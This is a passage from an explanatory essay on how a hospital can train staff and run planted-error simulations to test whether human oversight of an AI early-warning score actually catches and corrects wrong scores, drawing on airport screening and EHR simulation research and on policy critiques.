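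Neither programme involved AI. Both helped people pass on what they knew, which on the ward should raise the carry-through rate and the reporting rate for errors that somebody has noticed. It won't help a nurse notice that a score is wrong. Yuh and colleagues recommend a common technique for questioning AI outputs, the "two-challenge rule", which has the same limit. It requires anyone with a safety concern to voice it at least twice and then escalate if nobody responds. A ward nurse can follow the rule when she is worried about a patient, but if she believes a reassuring score, she has no concern to voice.

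The results on handovers still suggest that labelling information from the AI score could help. A hospital that already uses a standard handover form could add a line for this information, and filling it in would take a few seconds per patient.

### The hospital team on a small training budget

Suppose the hospital has eight wards and can spare 300 hours of staff time for training in the first year. It has 240 ward nurses, 50 physicians, 12 pharmacists, ten rapid response nurses, six IT staff and four managers who deal with the score. A one-hour general course on AI for all 322 would take 322 hours, which is already too much. The hospital could do this instead:

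| Who | What they learn | Time each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 ward nurses | To look at the patient before the score, what misleads the score, when to call | 15 minutes | 60 |
| 50 physicians | That the score is a forecast, what an override means, not to copy alerts without the label | 12 minutes | 10 |
| 12 pharmacists | Which drugs mislead the score and how to flag them | 30 minutes | 6 |
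| 10 rapid response nurses | How to take calls about the score at night | 2 hours | 20 |
| 6 IT staff | To recognise an override, and to tell the specialist before any update | 1 hour | 6 |
| 4 managers | What keeps an overseer from acting | 1 hour | 4 |
| The deputy | The whole system, alongside the specialist | 40 hours | 40 |
| 48 nurses and physicians, six from each ward | To practise the two-challenge rule together | 1 hour | 48 |

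This adds up to 194 hours. Another 40 hours would cover a ten-minute update for all ward nurses when the software changes. That leaves 66 hours for new and temporary staff, enough for 264 people at 15 minutes each.

The nurses' 15 minutes should include a real case in which the score was badly wrong. The EDPS recommends showing overseers examples of a system's failures and cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. That advice is for overseers, but there is no obvious reason it wouldn't help a ward nurse, who is more likely to remember a patient than a list of limitations.

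If the hospital has to cut something, it should cut the practice sessions first. Communication training has the best evidence of anything in the table, but that evidence comes from far longer programmes, and an hour for six people per ward may achieve very little. The hospital should cut the briefings for nurses and pharmacists last, because they take only 66 hours and are the main protection against errors that the software can't detect.

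Would this plan do better than the general course? Return to the example in which the hospital corrects 36% of the score's errors, with a reporting rate of 0.5, a detection rate of 0.9 and a carry-through rate of 0.8. Suppose that triggers and briefings raise reporting to 0.7, and that a clearer override raises carry-through to 0.9. The share corrected becomes

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57

If the general course affected only reporting, it would have to raise reporting from 0.5 to 0.79 to do as well. These numbers are invented, but such a large effect seems unlikely from a course that doesn't cover which readings the score uses.

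The training budget also leaves out the largest use of staff time, the daily checks. If the specialist or her deputy checks 20 targeted patients and six random ones every day, at five minutes each, the checks take 130 minutes a day, or about 790 hours a year. That is more than two and a half times the whole training budget, and only the managers can free up the time. Unless they do, better-informed colleagues will report errors to someone who has no time to look at them.

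## How can an organisation find out whether its overseer can intervene?

Even if the hospital has briefed its nurses, redesigned the physicians' screens and freed time for the nurse specialist's daily checks, it still doesn't know whether she can get a wrong score corrected. The best way to find out is to plant known errors in a safe copy of the workflow and follow each one from the first person who could notice it to the correction.

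Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for about 25 years, and some hospitals plant problems in simulated patient records. Neither practice tests an AI overseer together with her colleagues, so this evidence is indirect.

### Why records and override rates aren't enough

Training records are easy to check. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum give examples of items an auditor might tick off: the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much, she has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. All three concern the overseer and her tools, so a hospital could pass even if no nurse ever called her.

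Sign-offs have a similar weakness. In a post on a European Commission discussion forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Thokozile Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the organisation can probably prove that she did so, but not what she saw or whether she could still have changed the outcome. The point is sound, although Phiri promotes a framework for recording such details and so isn't neutral. Even a complete record of overrides would omit the errors that nobody noticed.

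Override rates look more informative because they measure behaviour. Suppose three wards each produce 1,000 scores, and each ward's overseer overrides ten.

| Ward (invented numbers) | Wrong scores | Wrong scores she overrides | Correct scores she overrides | Wrong scores that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

An override rate alone doesn't show whether an overseer can intervene. Three wards could all have a rate of 1%, even if ward A has a good system and an excellent overseer, ward B has an overseer who is passive or whom nobody calls, and ward C has an overseer who makes things worse.

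A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) cites evidence that US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. He also notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. A hospital that set a minimum override rate could meet it by overriding correct scores. Managers should still investigate a sudden change in the rate, but they can't tell from the rate alone whether oversight works.

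### Following planted errors through the ward

An end-to-end test of the early-warning score could work like this:

1. The organisers copy the score's software and the patient record onto a separate system and fill it with invented patients. Actors play the patients whom staff need to see.
2. They plant errors where such errors would first arise. A made-up breathing rate goes into the nurse's observations, for example, and not straight onto the specialist's screen. Most of the scores are correct.
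3. Ordinary staff, including agency nurses and night staff, work through the cases with their usual telephones, screens and workload.
4. Observers note when each error reaches the specialist, whether she recognises it and whether somebody corrects it.
5. Everyone goes through the missed errors together.

The organisers should decide beforehand what counts as a correction. On the ward, a correction could mean that a physician examines the patient within 30 minutes and the team acts on the result. Otherwise, they might count it as a success if someone wrote a note that nobody read.

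Sessions also need to be long enough for people to tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on.

Suppose the hospital runs 12 two-hour sessions with 50 scores each, five of them wrong. That makes 60 errors, with these invented results:

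| Stage | Errors | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error reaches the specialist | 24 of 60 | 40% | 29–53% |
| She recognises it | 22 of 24 | 92% | 74–98% |
| Somebody corrects it | 17 of 22 | 77% | 57–90% |
| All stages together | 17 of 60 | 28% | 19–41% |

The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate how far a percentage from a small sample might be from the true one. Here it is somewhat too narrow, because errors in the same session aren't independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the overall interval widens to about 16–45%, so more than half the errors remain even at the top of that range.

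Of the 43 errors that nobody corrected, 36 never reached the specialist, she missed two, and her colleagues failed to correct five that she had recognised. If the hospital had tested only her, it would have reported 92% and probably concluded that its oversight worked.

In the discussion afterwards, the organisers can find out why those 36 never reached the specialist. Some nurses may not have noticed anything, some may not have known that the specialist wanted to hear about it, and others may have rung her and got no answer. Knowing more about the score would help only some of these nurses. If the organisers also test what each nurse knows about the score, they can check whether those who know more report more errors.

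### What airports have learned from planted threats

In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that inserts fictional guns and other threats into X-ray images of real bags, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The software was meant to keep screeners alert and record their responses. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, she learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the fictional threat in the image.

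In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1.2 million of these inserted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests.

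Screeners who spotted more inserted images also found more of the real items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's image score multiplied the odds of passing a covert test by about 1.5. Planted errors can therefore measure a skill that matters in practice. But the screeners found inserted images more often than real items, so an airport that used only the images would overestimate how many real threats its screeners catch.

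The odds of finding an item were about 88% lower in the most complex covert tests than in the simplest, after adjusting for the type of item and a few other differences. A hospital could get almost any result it wanted by choosing easy or hard errors, so it should take its test errors from real incidents and publish examples with the results.

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many images an airport needs to compare screeners fairly. About 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison of groups, as long as the images were hard enough. When results have consequences for individuals, the ideal precision would have required between 357 and 728 images per screener in six months. In the invented test, only 24 errors reached the specialist. That is far too little data to grade her, let alone any one nurse, but her managers can use the results to improve the workflow.

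Inserted images test one person at a screen, so they are much like a test of the specialist alone. Buser and colleagues recommend also keeping covert tests, partly because these can include hand searches and pat-downs.

### Planted problems in hospitals

For *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (2014), Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues created two simulated intensive-care patients, each with 14 safety problems hidden in the electronic record. In their earlier simulations, everyday users of the record had missed most of the problems. According to the review *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, participants did better on a second test with a different patient. If a hospital repeats its test, the results will therefore partly reflect what staff learned from the previous one. That learning is good for patients, but to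 judge whether a new screen or briefing helped, the hospital should include some people who have not taken the test before.

Bordley, Sakata and colleagues (2018), in *Use of a Novel, Electronic Health Record Centered, Interprofessional Intensive Care Unit Rounding Simulation*, tested teams rather than individuals. Junior doctors, nurses and pharmacists each reviewed a simulated record with planted problems and then discussed the patient together, as they would on a ward round. AHRQ's *Electronic Health Record Solutions for Accurate Reporting of Data*, a US health agency's summary of the wider project, reports that only three of the record's 152 views had users in all three professions, and most had users in just one. Giving everyone the same printout in a ward test would hide these differences, which are one of the main reasons information fails to reach an overseer.

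Some nursing schools use a "room of horror", a simulated hospital room with planted hazards. In *Simulative learning in the room of horror*, nearly all groups of students missed that a patient with documented influenza had no isolation precautions. The organisers didn't record a detection rate, so they can't tell whether the next class does better. The students also reported more errors than the organisers had planted.

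### False alarms, alert staff and patient safety

Those extra errors may have been real hazards that the organisers had overlooked, or they may have been false alarms. A ward test has to distinguish the two, because a nurse who reports everything will report every error. If the nurses in the invented test queried all 600 scores, the reporting rate would be 100%, but the specialist would need 50 hours to answer the calls at five minutes each. The organisers should therefore also count how often nurses query or override correct scores. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms at the airport, because the software's count of rejected bags included many that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

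The invented test also makes errors unusually common, with one score in ten wrong, and people are more likely to overlook rare things. The airport inserted threats into only 2.9% of bags. To plant 60 errors at a rate of 3%, the hospital would need 2,000 scores, more than three times as many as in the 12 sessions. If it can't test that many, it should expect staff to miss more errors on a normal day than they did in the test.

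Staff will probably also be more careful when they know somebody is watching. The screeners knew that the software recorded their performance, and nurses in a simulation will almost certainly notice the actors. The 28% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. As a check, the hospital can look for patients who deteriorated on ordinary shifts despite a low score and find out whether anyone told the specialist. This check needs no actors, but it misses errors that did no visible harm.

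Planting wrong scores on the live ward could harm patients, though it might seem more realistic. Airports can run such tests with real bags because they can hold a bag until the screener has looked again. On a ward, a false score of 94 could lead a physician to treat a healthy patient, and a false 12 could lead a nurse to leave a sick one alone. Even an invented patient on the live list would take attention away from real ones.

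A safer compromise is to use the real ward with simulated patients. *Implementing an Interprofessional Simulation Program for Paediatric Patient Safety* (2026) describes such sessions on a children's unit, with scenarios based on the unit's own errors. Simulation there can reveal problems with equipment and procedures that would be missed in a classroom. The copied record must be unmistakably labelled, and the nurse in charge should be able to end a session as soon as real patients need the staff.

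### Should organisations have to prove that oversight works?

Green would not let a government agency rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. He reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms and compared their expectations with research on how people behave. He concludes that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

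He adds that such policies can do harm, because officials can use the promise of human oversight to justify a flawed algorithm, then blame the human when something goes wrong. For example, after Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

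Green therefore wants agencies to assume human oversight won't work unless they can show otherwise. Before adopting a high-stakes algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all. It would then test how people work with the algorithm, starting with laypeople because this is quick and cheap, and moving on to practitioners. The agency could go ahead only if decisions improved, people could do the oversight expected of them, and the public or a democratically accountable body approved its report. It would have to keep monitoring after adoption.

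Langer, Lazar and Baum see the value of such tests, but raise the most obvious objection, that they require a lot of time and expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and an organisation might have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing only if the results are unclear. This seems wrong for the ward, because the specialist could easily pass a checklist while most errors never reached her. It would make more sense to require a test wherever mistakes can do serious harm.

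A large hospital can spare the time for these sessions. Twelve two-hour sessions with six staff and two observers take 192 hours, about the same as the 194 hours of training in the plan for the invented hospital, and preparation takes additional time. A small clinic might not be able to spare that much. Its software supplier could test the design for many clinics at once, but could not test whether a particular clinic's receptionist passes on a warning.

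Delay may also leave patients without a useful score while the hospital collects evidence. Green replies that an agency which doesn't adopt an algorithm can still pursue other reforms. The hospital could also introduce and test the score on one ward before relying on it elsewhere.

Green's evidence is mostly about people who use an algorithm's advice to make decisions. It is less relevant to a trained overseer with time for the job, so it supports demanding proof more than it supports predicting that she will fail. Under his proposal, an agency could also test practitioners in a laboratory without the colleagues they depend on. For the nurse specialist, that test would produce the misleading 92%, so the proof should cover the whole chain, including her colleagues.

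### What current rules and guidance ask organisations to measure

The AI Act doesn't require an organisation to prove that its overseer can intervene. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and prescribes no test. In 2025, Langer, Lazar and Baum reported that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and their international counterparts ISO and IEC, were still developing standards on the subject. They warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an organisation can justify it afterwards.

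Researchers have proposed more specific measures. At the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, according to Langer and colleagues, a working group suggested measuring:

- the overseer's knowledge, motivation and mental workload;
- the AI system's performance with and without oversight;
- how long it takes to resolve a problem, and whether people follow the agreed procedure;
- the organisation's documentation, costs and overall success.

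Comparing performance with and without oversight comes closest to the end-to-end test, because errors that never reach the overseer would still lower performance. But an organisation would need the rate for each stage to find out which stage kept those errors from reaching the overseer.

Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Organisations using their 2026 template describe measurable results of oversight, such as fewer errors, but the template doesn't set a limit on how many errors are acceptable. A hospital has to set that limit itself, and should do so before it sees its results.
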